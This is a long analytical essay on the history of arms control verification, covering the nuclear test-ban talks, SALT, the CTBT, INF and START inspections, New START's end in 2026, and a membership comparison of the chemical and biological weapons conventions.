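The sequence supports the espionage explanation, with a qualification. Around 1960 the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, despite Khrushchev's boasts, and photographs could reveal the bluff. In memoirs published in 1974, he said that inspectors would have discovered the country's weakness, which might have encouraged an attack. By late 1961 American officials had learned the truth from satellites and were saying so publicly. After that, refusing inspection could no longer protect this secret, though it could still protect many others.

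### The test ban, 1958 to 1963

A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris, which other countries can collect outside the tester's borders. An underground test may release none, so the main evidence is a tremor that resembles a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to tell underground tests from earthquakes.

Their most promising method for telling explosions from earthquakes used the direction of the first ground movement at each seismic station. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every station should first record a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. One clear pull therefore rules out an explosion. But background noise can hide the first movement when the tremor is small or far away.

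The scientists proposed about 180 control posts around the world. They thought these could identify most earthquakes with the strength of a 5-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT). Between 20 and 100 tremors of at least that strength would remain unexplained each year. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some of these tremors to look for disturbed ground, drilling equipment or radioactive material.

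This estimate held for only a few months. American underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than expected, so the same network would have left many more tremors unexplained. American physicists then calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. At that reduction, a 5-kiloton test would look like an explosion of less than 20 tons. Digging such a cavity in secret would have been an enormous job, but the calculation gave opponents of a ban an objection that could not be fully answered with any practical network.

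#### Three inspections or seven

In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested that the two sides agree on a yearly quota of inspections without trying to settle every technical dispute. In 1960 the Americans wanted about 20 in the Soviet Union and the Soviets offered three, but they withdrew the offer the following year. In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three, apparently because he believed that an American negotiator had told a Soviet colleague this would be enough. The Americans denied it and asked for eight to ten, then seven. They could ask for fewer than before partly because new research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes of the relevant size than previously thought.

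Soviet negotiators had long described compulsory inspection as espionage. According to a secret American paper of 1963, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders mainly feared that inspection would reveal targets for an attack on their nuclear forces. They also objected to any independent authority on Soviet territory. This is a private American judgement, not a Soviet record, but the Americans had little reason to invent a respectable excuse for their opponent.

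Fear of espionage explains why the Soviet Union refused unlimited inspection better than it explains why it would accept three visits but not seven. American proposals limited each visit to a few hundred square kilometres. Even at 500 square kilometres each, seven visits would have covered less than 0.02 per cent of the Soviet Union. Many of the suspicious tremors would have been in remote earthquake zones such as Kamchatka and the Kuril Islands. Khrushchev had asked for precautions against spying, and Kennedy had replied that the two sides could arrange them. One badly placed visit might still have revealed something valuable, but a government willing to accept three visits probably had reasons besides espionage for refusing four more.

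Khrushchev also had to think about his standing at home. He complained that he had persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept three inspections and then looked foolish when the Americans demanded more. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even seven inspections were too few.

The two sides also disagreed about how many automatic seismic stations the Soviet Union should accept, how inspectors would choose which tremors to investigate, and who would serve on the teams. In 1961 the Soviet Union had demanded that a three-member council, on which it would have a veto, run the control system. It resumed testing that September, ending a pause of almost three years. The American weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, also wanted to continue testing. So even if the two sides had settled on five inspections, they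 might still have failed to agree on the rest.

#### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators stopped trying to ban all nuclear tests. In less than two weeks they agreed on a treaty that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Underground tests remained legal as long as their radioactive debris did not cross a border.

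When the negotiators of this agreement gave up inspection, they also gave up the ban on underground tests, because weapons designers on both sides wanted to continue testing underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The speed of the agreement therefore doesn't settle whether inspection had been the obstacle. Leaders may have wanted a complete ban that they could not verify, but it is equally consistent with the outcome that neither military would have accepted a complete ban and their governments could avoid saying so by arguing over inspectors.

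### Whether "adequate" verification is a political settlement

In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher uses the history of the test-ban talks to argue, like Daley, that no technical study can settle how much verification is enough. People who think the other side wants to cheat and that a small violation would be dangerous need far more evidence than people who see continued testing as the greater risk. "Adequate" verification is therefore whatever standard a coalition of supporters can agree on, at home as well as abroad. Opponents can challenge that standard at any time by pointing to a smaller explosion or a cleverer way to hide one.

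Gallagher's argument allows for sincere disagreement, since a senator who trusts the Soviet Union less than the president does may sincerely want more inspections. If Gallagher is right, better instruments alone won't end the dispute, because the people who disagree about seismology also disagree about the value of the treaty.

If fear of espionage was the main obstacle, agreement should follow once inspection becomes more acceptable to the state that feared it. If the dispute was mostly about the value of a ban, as Gallagher argues, opponents should instead find another objection.

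New talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in 1977 and provide a partial test of whether inspection was the obstacle. The Soviet Union agreed to tamper-proof seismic stations on its territory and to voluntary inspections, under which a state could refuse a request but would have to explain why. These terms went well beyond those of 1963. American resistance then centred on whether old warheads would remain reliable without testing. President Carter's negotiators reached no treaty before he left office, and the Reagan administration abandoned the talks in 1982. They failed even though Soviet secrecy had become less of an obstacle, but relations had also collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the failure does not prove that a ban was impossible.

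The history doesn't fully support Gallagher's argument either. American demands fell from 20 inspections to seven as seismology improved, so technical work could lower the political standard as well as raise it. She also says less about why the Soviet Union was so reluctant to let in even a few foreigners. In 1959 it accepted unrestricted inspection in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets, which suggests that it objected to what inspectors might see rather than to inspection itself. Fear of exposing secrets better explains Soviet policy up to about 1962, while Gallagher's argument better explains why the two sides could not settle on a number of inspections between three and seven, and why American opposition outlasted the quarrel over inspectors.

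### The 1964 freeze and the 1972 agreement

The freeze proposed in 1964 would have covered missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspections inside factories. It failed after the Soviet Union refused inspectors, but documents that Coe and Vaynman collected show that American officials did not want such inspections at home either. They feared that inspectors might learn how American warheads would get past missile defences. They concluded that inspecting production plants was against the national interest, but that they could not verify the freeze without doing so.

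Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which could reliably count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, which is good evidence that monitoring shaped what the agreement covered. The drawback was that the agreement set no limit on how many warheads a missile could carry, and both sides went on to add thousands.

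Satellites explain only part of the change. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, and the freeze failed anyway. By 1972 the pictures were better, Soviet missile sites were easier to recognise, and the Soviet Union was more willing to tolerate being watched. The terms had also become much more attractive to Moscow. In 1964 the United States had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved that lead. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. Even with nothing to hide, the Soviet government would have had good reason to refuse the freeze and accept SALT I.

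John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage at once with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon signed on the same day as the SALT agreement. Satellites made it possible to check the bargain, but the two governments had come to want it for other reasons.

### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

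Diplomats eventually dealt with the technical problem of verifying a test ban by giving scientists time to work on it together. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from East and West. Over the next two decades they designed a worldwide seismic network and tried it out in three large exercises. By the time formal negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994, governments shared data and methods that their predecessors in 1958 had lacked.

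The treaty they completed in 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations detect tremors in the ground, and other stations detect sound waves in the oceans and the air or sample the air for radioactive material. If the treaty enters into force, a member will be able to request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which will go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to testing, an arrangement known as managed access.

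Fear of spying still affected the bargaining. China wanted to make inspections harder to approve and to prevent other countries' intelligence from triggering them, while the United States wanted them to be quick and easy to obtain. But the negotiators compromised. India blocked consensus in Geneva, objecting that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm and could not enter into force without Indian ratification. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

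In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48; approval required a two-thirds majority. Verification was one of the opponents' main arguments. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, which the conservative Heritage Foundation published a few days before the vote, Spring (1999) called the treaty unverifiable because seismic stations could miss very small underground explosions. This was a real weakness, because the treaty bans even the smallest nuclear explosion and no network can detect every one.

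Yet Spring would have opposed the treaty even with better monitoring. He also argued that the United States could not keep its arsenal reliable without testing, and that Russia or China could veto any punishment in the Security Council. He counted the monitoring system itself against the treaty, because he thought people would mistake a lack of detections for proof that nobody was cheating. By this reasoning, adding stations could make the problem worse. Some senators may have cared more about detection than he did, but Spring's case is close to what Gallagher describes, in which verification is one of several objections that would have remained however much the instruments improved.

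The treaty has 188 signatories but still has not entered into force because it lacks ratifications from nine states whose approval it requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of a group that campaigns for the treaty. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates provisionally and, according to the speech, performs better than the negotiators expected. In 2006, when it was still incomplete, it detected North Korea's first test, which was probably smaller than a kiloton.

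Inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot begin until it enters into force. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, and the seismic data are inconclusive. An inspection soon afterward might have helped settle the question, but the Senate had rejected the treaty, partly on the ground that small tests were too hard to detect. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to the alleged Chinese and Russian tests. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites until the treaty enters into force. Some governments dismissed this idea as premature when campaigners raised it in 2005.

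## The missile treaties from 1987 to 2026

In 1987 the Soviet Union, which had kept foreign inspectors away from its weapons for four decades, agreed to let Americans live beside one of its missile factories for up to thirteen years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These included the Soviet SS-20, which threatened Western Europe, and the American Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. Satellites alone could not check the ban, because both missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night and hide under cover.

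### How the two sides changed places

The first round of talks ended in late 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out because American missiles had begun to arrive in Europe. Coe and Vaynman instead blame a dispute over inspection. They write that the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which would have opened almost any missile-related site, and that the Soviet Union refused for fear of exposing its weapons. But the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of American and Soviet documents, dates the proposal to March 1987. If that date is right, the proposal can hardly have ended talks that broke down more than three years earlier, and the arrival of the missiles explains the walkout well enough.

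Soviet policy was already changing by March 1987. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev had told Oleg Grinevsky, his negotiator at the Stockholm conference on military activities in Europe, to accept on-site inspection. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification*, report that the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB objected, and that the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, repeatedly accused Grinevsky of "state treason". In February 1987 the Politburo agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from long-range weapons and missile defence. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive verification than the Americans were prepared to accept. In June the Soviet Union accepted inspection of missile factories and storage sites, and in July it agreed to give up its missiles in Asia as well as Europe.

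Washington now had to consider accepting its own proposal, which would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to factories that worked on radar or stealth aircraft. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials concluded that they could not accept this, and the CIA recommended doing without inspections. Some officials may never have meant the proposal seriously. A participant recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that parts of the Reagan administration wanted no agreement and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because such inspections were unrealistic.

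In late August 1987 the American negotiators eased their demands, which Time called an extraordinary turnaround for Reagan. The wider ban gave them a respectable reason. If each side could keep a hundred missiles, inspectors would have to count them, and a hidden missile could pass for a permitted one. Under a complete ban, a single missile seen anywhere would prove a violation, and neither side could openly train crews or carry out test flights. Coe and Vaynman make the opposite point about nuclear weapons, that a ban needs closer monitoring than a high limit. Both can be true, because a few hidden SS-20s with untrained crews would have added little to the thousands of other warheads the Soviet Union was allowed to keep.

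The American team also had trouble deciding how much verification was enough. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), one official describes a cycle in which somebody would think of a way to cheat, the team would devise a way to detect it, and the next day somebody would find a way around that. Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal. The official says nobody could settle the matter until the team was ready to recognise that "this is as good as we can get". Vaynman recounts that verification was still at the top of the list of unresolved issues when Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room in September.

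### What the inspectors could see

The final treaty let inspectors visit the bases and depots that each side had declared, watch the destruction of the missiles, and come back at short notice to check that none had returned. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Neither side could demand entry to a site the other had not declared.

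Factories were the hardest sites to verify. A plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and would continue to assemble the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked alike from outside, and inspectors who opened every missile would have learned a great deal about the SS-25. The negotiators therefore kept the inspectors outside the fence, where they measured what came through the gate and X-rayed part of any container large enough to hold an SS-20. The image was enough to identify the missile but didn't reveal how the SS-25 worked. Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a plant at Magna, Utah.

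The Soviet Union continued to guard its secrets at Votkinsk. In May 1988, when the two governments thought they had settled every detail, Soviet officials raised a new objection about which containers inspectors could examine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Announcement From Shultz Was Premature*, the draft rules would have accidentally let the Americans see a different missile, presumably a new one. The negotiators exempted containers that were wider than an SS-20 but too short to hold one. In March 1990, Soviet officials moved several missiles out of the plant before the Americans could X-ray them, and the two sides had to renegotiate how the scanner should work.

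Quarrels like these did not delay the destruction of the missiles. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and within three years the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Harahan (2019) records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the last of 654 SS-20s was destroyed in May 1991 at Kapustin Yar, where an American and a Soviet officer signed the inspection report together.

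### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the signature alone is weak evidence of motives. Suppose the treaty was worth 2 to the Soviet government, and that the government would suffer a harm of 10 if the United States used what the inspectors learned. If Moscow put the chance of that at 30 per cent, the expected harm would be 3 and it would refuse. It would accept if negotiators redesigned the inspections to expose half as much, which would reduce the expected harm to 1.5. It would also accept if it came to trust Washington more and put the chance at 10 per cent, or if the treaty became worth 4. Each of these changes would lead to the same signature, so only the order of events can help to tell them apart.

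#### A safer form of inspection

Coe and Vaynman argue that both governments came to see the transparency–security trade-off as mild. The scanner at Votkinsk and the limits on access are good evidence for this, since they gave each side most of the assurance it wanted while revealing far fewer secrets. The American retreat in August 1987 also fits their argument well. The United States had demanded unlimited access while it expected a refusal. It dropped the demand when it faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors in its own factories, although its secrets had not changed and its suspicion of Moscow had changed little.

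The Soviet decision fits less well. Gorbachev offered very intrusive verification in April, four months before the Americans narrowed their demands, so the safer design cannot have persuaded him. To explain his change of mind, Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo records in which Soviet leaders concluded that the armed forces resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This is still a reassessment of the risk, but it happened because new leaders doubted their generals, not because the sites or the secrets in them had changed.

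#### Trust before verification

Wheeler and colleagues argue that verification requires trust. American officials treated inspection as a substitute for trust, but Soviet diplomats disagreed. One told the disarmament committee in Geneva in 1981 that verification should not rest on "total distrust", and another wrote in 1983 that agreements required a certain degree of mutual trust. Americans tended to hear this as an excuse for secrecy. Wheeler and colleagues think the diplomats had a point, because a government that admits inspectors makes itself vulnerable and will do so only if it expects the other side not to take advantage.

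They say Gorbachev had to believe both that Reagan meant no harm and that a president weakened by scandal and the loss of the Senate could still deliver what he promised. They trace the first belief to the summits at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that after Reykjavik, Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before. The Americans offered few concessions of their own, but they did not exploit the Soviet ones. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later said that the administration had avoided challenging the legitimacy of the Soviet system, had kept arms control separate from other disputes, and had not gloated when Moscow gave way.

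This account is right that the summits came before the concessions, but much of the evidence for Gorbachev's trust comes from memoirs and interviews produced after the Cold War had ended well. The records from 1987 show less warmth. In his memoirs Gorbachev called the April meeting with Shultz a milestone, but two days after it he told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty". He told Shultz that the American position amounted to extortion, and told colleagues that Shultz was stiff because of his ties to the military-industrial complex. Wheeler and colleagues report these remarks themselves, but reply that Gorbachev distinguished Reagan from the hawks around him.

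A more basic problem is how they identify trust. They judge that a leader trusts if he accepts vulnerability, and their main example of accepting vulnerability is accepting inspectors, so it is unsurprising that they find trust wherever a government has let inspectors in. Keating and Ruzicka, whom they cite, hold that people who truly trust hardly feel vulnerable. On that view, a leader who knows he is taking a risk does not yet trust. Avoiding the circular reasoning requires evidence of trust that is independent of the decision to admit inspectors. Chernyaev's recollection is one of the few pieces of such evidence.

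Another objection is that the Soviet Union had no choice. Brookings (2016) points out that Gorbachev questioned military spending when the economy was in a dire state. Wheeler and colleagues accept that he could not have won over his colleagues without this pressure, but note that his rivals for the leadership in 1985, Grigory Romanov and Viktor Grishin, would probably have met the same economic problems with more confrontation. This seems right, and it shows that the choice of leader mattered, but Gorbachev could have differed from his rivals in many ways besides his trust in an American president. Chernyaev also said Gorbachev believed that nobody would attack the Soviet Union. A leader who believes that has less reason to worry about what an inspector might see, whoever is president.

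#### A gamble on a changing rival

Vaynman holds that the treaty was possible without trust. She expects hostile governments to risk closely monitored agreements of this kind after political upheaval. Reagan's advisers in Miami were still arguing over whether Gorbachev and the other new leaders in Moscow really intended to cooperate, and they wanted inspectors at a factory gate. This fits Vaynman's theory and is hard to reconcile with the view that trust came first on both sides.

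Vaynman's evidence about Moscow is thinner. In late 1986 Soviet advisers wrote about Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman infers that they must have wondered whether the United States had become more serious about restraint, but acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. A memorandum in the National Security Archive collection suggests that they drew a different lesson. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev urged Gorbachev to separate the missile talks from the dispute over missile defence. He argued mainly that the scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He also hoped to offset the bad impression that renewed Soviet nuclear testing would make in Europe. Yakovlev seems to have seen American politics as a reason to hurry, and he did not cite trust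 in Reagan. His memorandum dealt with the agenda, not inspectors, so it does not explain why Gorbachev accepted them.

Moscow also had its own reasons to want the treaty. The Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders more than almost any other weapon, and the military supported eliminating it, although many officers objected to giving up 239 new SS-23 missiles, which they said had a range of only 400 kilometres. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the treaty "hugely unequal" but say that Soviet leaders saw it as being in the national interest. They describe it as all that Moscow could salvage from Gorbachev's proposal to abolish nuclear weapons.

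The explanations most likely apply to different governments and different stages. Gorbachev's worldview, including his view of Reagan, made him willing to accept inspectors at all. Uncertainty about Gorbachev made the Americans willing to risk cooperating with him, with safeguards. The trade-off then determined how far the inspectors could go, and it restrained the Americans at least as much as the Soviets.

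### Strategic arms from 1991 to 2010

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two governments signed in 1991, extended this approach to long-range weapons. Its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle behind it. Each side declares every missile, launcher and bomber, and reports what happens to each one from the day it enters the accounts until it is destroyed or converted. Inspectors then check a sample of the declarations at short notice. A missile missing from the accounts would be a violation wherever anyone saw it, so inspectors don't have to search the country for hidden ones.

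The Moscow Treaty of 2002 abandoned this level of detail. It limited each side to 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012, let each choose its own mix of weapons, and had no verification provisions of its own. George W. Bush had said in November 2001 that he didn't need a treaty with Vladimir Putin but would gladly put their understanding in writing. Both governments expected to keep using START I's inspections, so the Moscow Treaty relied less on trust than it appeared to. The treaty also suited the Pentagon, which wanted to keep the warheads it removed and be free to put them back.

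| Treaty | In force | Limit on warheads | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 | Many types of short-notice inspection; permanent monitoring of missile factories; missile-test data |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | 1,700–2,200 | None of its own; START I's until December 2009 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side; data exchange twice a year; frequent notifications |

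New START simplified the older system. It ended permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, where Americans had been stationed since 1988, and gave every missile and bomber its own identification number. On ten of the 18 yearly inspections, a team could go to a missile or submarine base, where the host country told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The team chose one missile, and the host opened its nose cone. The warheads were covered so that inspectors could count them but not study them.

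Satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, but inspecting a small sample of missiles can deter a good deal of cheating. If Russia had secretly put an extra warhead on one in ten of its missiles, ten inspections a year, each of one missile picked at random, would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the altered missiles in the first year and an 88 per cent chance over two years.

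Inspection was heaviest under the treaties of 1987 and 1991, when relations were neither at their best nor at their worst. The friendlier leaders of 2002 wrote no inspection into their treaty, and the 2010 treaty, signed two years after Russia's war with Georgia, provided for a moderate amount. In 1983, when relations were at their worst, there was no agreement at all. If governments needed trust before they would accept inspectors, the 2002 treaty should have included more inspection than the 1987 one, and if inspection only replaced missing trust, there should have been most of it in 1983. The pattern is roughly what Vaynman's theory predicts, though four treaties between the same two states are a very small sample, and she already knew about them when she devised the theory.

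In her doctoral thesis, *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, Alecsandru (2020) draws on interviews to study how trust arose during the SALT II, Moscow Treaty and New START talks. She agrees with Wheeler and colleagues that trust comes first, but complains that they treat it as something Gorbachev simply had and neglect what Reagan did to earn it. In her account, leaders and chief negotiators build trust through how they deal with each other, and their level of trust then shapes how they resolve the transparency–security trade-off. She criticises Coe and Vaynman for leaving negotiators out of their list of ways around the trade-off.

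The criticism is fair, because the same inspection can look safe to one leader and dangerous to another. But Alecsandru, like others who write about trust, still has to explain why trust led to intrusive inspections in one treaty and none in another. Trust may make inspection tolerable at first and unnecessary once the trust is well established, but then the amount of inspection in a treaty reveals little about how much trust there was. All three negotiations she studied also ended in a signed treaty. To show that trust made the difference, she would need a comparable case in which negotiators failed to build trust and the talks broke down over verification.

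### Whether inspection sustained trust

Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust and made further agreements possible. If inspections also helped maintain that trust, relations should have worsened when they stopped. Inspections stopped several times between 2001 and 2023, for different reasons.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. By the mid-2000s, Russia had begun developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which according to American intelligence could fly well beyond 500 kilometres. American officials said Russia had tested the missile to a long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other kinds of missile, and to a short range from a mobile one, so that neither set of tests would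 look like a violation. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia at first denied that the missile existed and later said its range was only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

Russia cheated after the inspectors had left, but their departure may not be the reason. They would probably have missed the 9M729 missile anyway. They could visit declared bases and former bases, but the treaty exempted factories from ordinary inspection. Their permanent post was outside Votkinsk, which built ballistic missiles, and another company designed the 9M729. The United States learned about the missile through its own intelligence. Russia also had a motive that inspectors could not have removed. Putin complained in 2007 that countries near Russia were acquiring missiles of this kind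 while the treaty forbade Russia to have them.

Even so, continued inspection might have helped once the accusation was made, because a visit to measure the missile and its launcher might have given the treaty's commission for resolving disputes some evidence to discuss. Mayhew and colleagues blame the collapse partly on the two governments' failure to make full use of that commission. They recommend raising such concerns early and in private, because positions harden once an accusation is public. In January 2019 Russia displayed a container for the missile near Moscow, but the Americans stayed away, saying that a static display could not prove the missile's range. By then neither side had much will to save the treaty. A former American official recalls in New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts* that in 2017 the White House adopted a strategy for responding to the violation. The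 United States withdrew in August 2019.

A gap in inspections a few years earlier did far less harm. START I expired in December 2009 and New START did not take effect until February 2011, so for fourteen months the United States and Russia could not inspect each other's strategic weapons. Neither accused the other of using the gap to build up its forces. The two governments were trying to improve relations and expected inspections to resume.

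Relations then deteriorated while inspection was working well. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the United States made its accusation about the 9M729 the same year. Each country's inspectors continued to visit the other's missile and bomber bases throughout, and both governments met New START's limits by the deadline in February 2018. By March 2020 the inspectors had carried out 328 inspections. Inspection can therefore continue with very little trust, as long as both governments still want the treaty. The record also counts against the hope that regular contact and clean reports will build trust in general, since nine years of both did not noticeably slow the decline. The inspectors could confirm how many warheads a missile carried, but the two governments were quarrelling about other matters.

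#### The end of inspections under New START

In March 2020 the two sides stopped inspections because of the Covid pandemic. In early 2021 they agreed to extend the treaty for five years, although no inspector had visited for almost a year. When the United States wanted to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia refused. It said that Western sanctions, imposed after its invasion of Ukraine that February, made it hard for its own inspectors to travel and gave the Americans an unfair advantage. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission. Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February 2023 but promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

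Putin's justification for the suspension resembled Coe and Vaynman's argument. He said that the West was helping Ukraine to attack bases for Russia's strategic bombers, and that it was absurd to let Americans inspect such places at the same time. The risk of exposure had certainly grown, since the United States was giving Ukraine intelligence. But Russia had already refused inspections in August, four months before Ukrainian drones first struck the bomber base at Engels, and its complaint then was about unequal access. American inspectors had also been visiting the same bases for nine years, and commercial satellites could photograph the bombers parked there. Russia probably wanted to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine as well as to protect its bases. Fear of exposure better explains why Russia refused to resume inspections during the war than why it first refused them.

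The Americans knew less after inspections stopped. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024, but that it could not be sure. It did not believe Russia had gone far above the limit. The United States could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, so the doubt was mostly about how many warheads the missiles carried, which inspectors used to check.

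### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but they reached no formal agreement. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it a bad deal that Russia was violating and said American experts should work on a new, modernised treaty. The following week, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither Putin's offer nor Lavrov's pledge would have brought the inspectors back. According to Mayhew and colleagues, nothing had replaced the treaty as of April 2026, and several nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals or raising their stated ceilings.

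Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, proposes a binding treaty between the United States and Russia that concentrates on inspections and the exchange of information and drops numerical limits, nearly the reverse of what Putin offered. He puts much of the blame for the present situation on Russia, for undermining existing treaties, and on China, for refusing to negotiate while it expands its forces. But he also criticises supporters of arms control for tying their proposals to disarmament and losing touch with defence officials. He thinks formal arms control can still help manage competition between governments that deeply mistrust each other.

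Inspections could be useful even in a treaty that doesn't limit weapons. An American planner who knows only that Russia has between 1,500 and 2,500 deployed warheads may feel obliged to prepare for 2,500. If inspectors can confirm a declaration of 1,700, the United States can avoid preparing for 800 warheads that don't exist, and Russian planners would benefit in the same way. A treaty without limits would also avoid the argument over China, whose growing arsenal makes many Americans unwilling to accept a fixed limit on their own.

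Under Albertson's treaty, however, each government would reveal as much as before and get less in return. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state accepts the risks of inspection in return for a share of what both sides save by not arming. Without limits, the only savings come from better information, and a government planning to expand may prefer to keep its rival uncertain. The treaty would therefore suit two states that are roughly content with their forces and mainly fear being surprised. It is less clear why Russia would accept it, since Russia turned away inspectors in 2022 even though the treaty then in force also limited American forces.

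## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspections and one without

The effect of inspection on membership can be seen only in treaties that more than two governments can join. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are open to every state, and each bans a whole class of weapon. The biological convention has no inspectors. Its members have agreed to send each other yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and vaccine plants, but only about half of them do. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office, notes that the biological convention doesn't require members to set up a national body to oversee compliance, whereas the chemical convention does.

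The chemical convention has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare their chemical weapons and any plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the inspectors regularly visit declared military and industrial sites, carry out challenge inspections on request and investigate alleged attacks. Before the Covid pandemic they made about 240 industrial inspections a year, with nearly 5,000 plants eligible. The average plant had about a 5 per cent chance of a visit that year, though plants handling the most dangerous chemicals were much more likely to be inspected.

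### Which treaty grew faster

The chemical convention gained members faster than the biological one. It should have grown more slowly if inspection kept many states out. The table counts each state from the day it formally joined, using the dates in OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018) and in the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the biological convention. The percentages are the number of parties divided by the number of United Nations members at the time. They are approximate because a few parties, such as the Holy See, are not UN members.

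| Time since opening for signature | Biological convention (no inspectors) | Chemical convention (inspectors) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 73 (50%) | 106 (57%) |
| 10 years | 94 (60%) | 148 (77%) |
| 20 years | 124 (71%) | 188 (97%) |
| Late 2026 | 189 | 193 |

The two treaties opened 21 years apart, so a fairer test considers only states that could have joined either one at the same time. When the chemical convention opened in January 1993, 62 states were outside the biological convention, excluding those that inherited membership from a former federation or colonial power. Fifty joined the chemical convention first and ten joined the biological one first, according to dates kept by the OPCW and the Arms Control Association. Egypt and Israel have joined neither.

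Six of the 50 have still not joined the biological convention: Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia and Syria. UNODA estimates that membership would cost Chad $64 and Haiti $128. All six have already accepted the more demanding chemical convention, so most have probably just never given the biological one much attention.

#### What spoils the comparison

The chemical convention penalises states that stay outside it, which gives them a reason to join quickly that the biological convention does not offer. Members may not sell the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, and since 2000 they have not traded a second group of chemicals with them either. A state that had not joined by the day the treaty took effect also had no vote on how the new organisation would begin its work. Thirteen states, including the United States and China, joined in the five days before that date.

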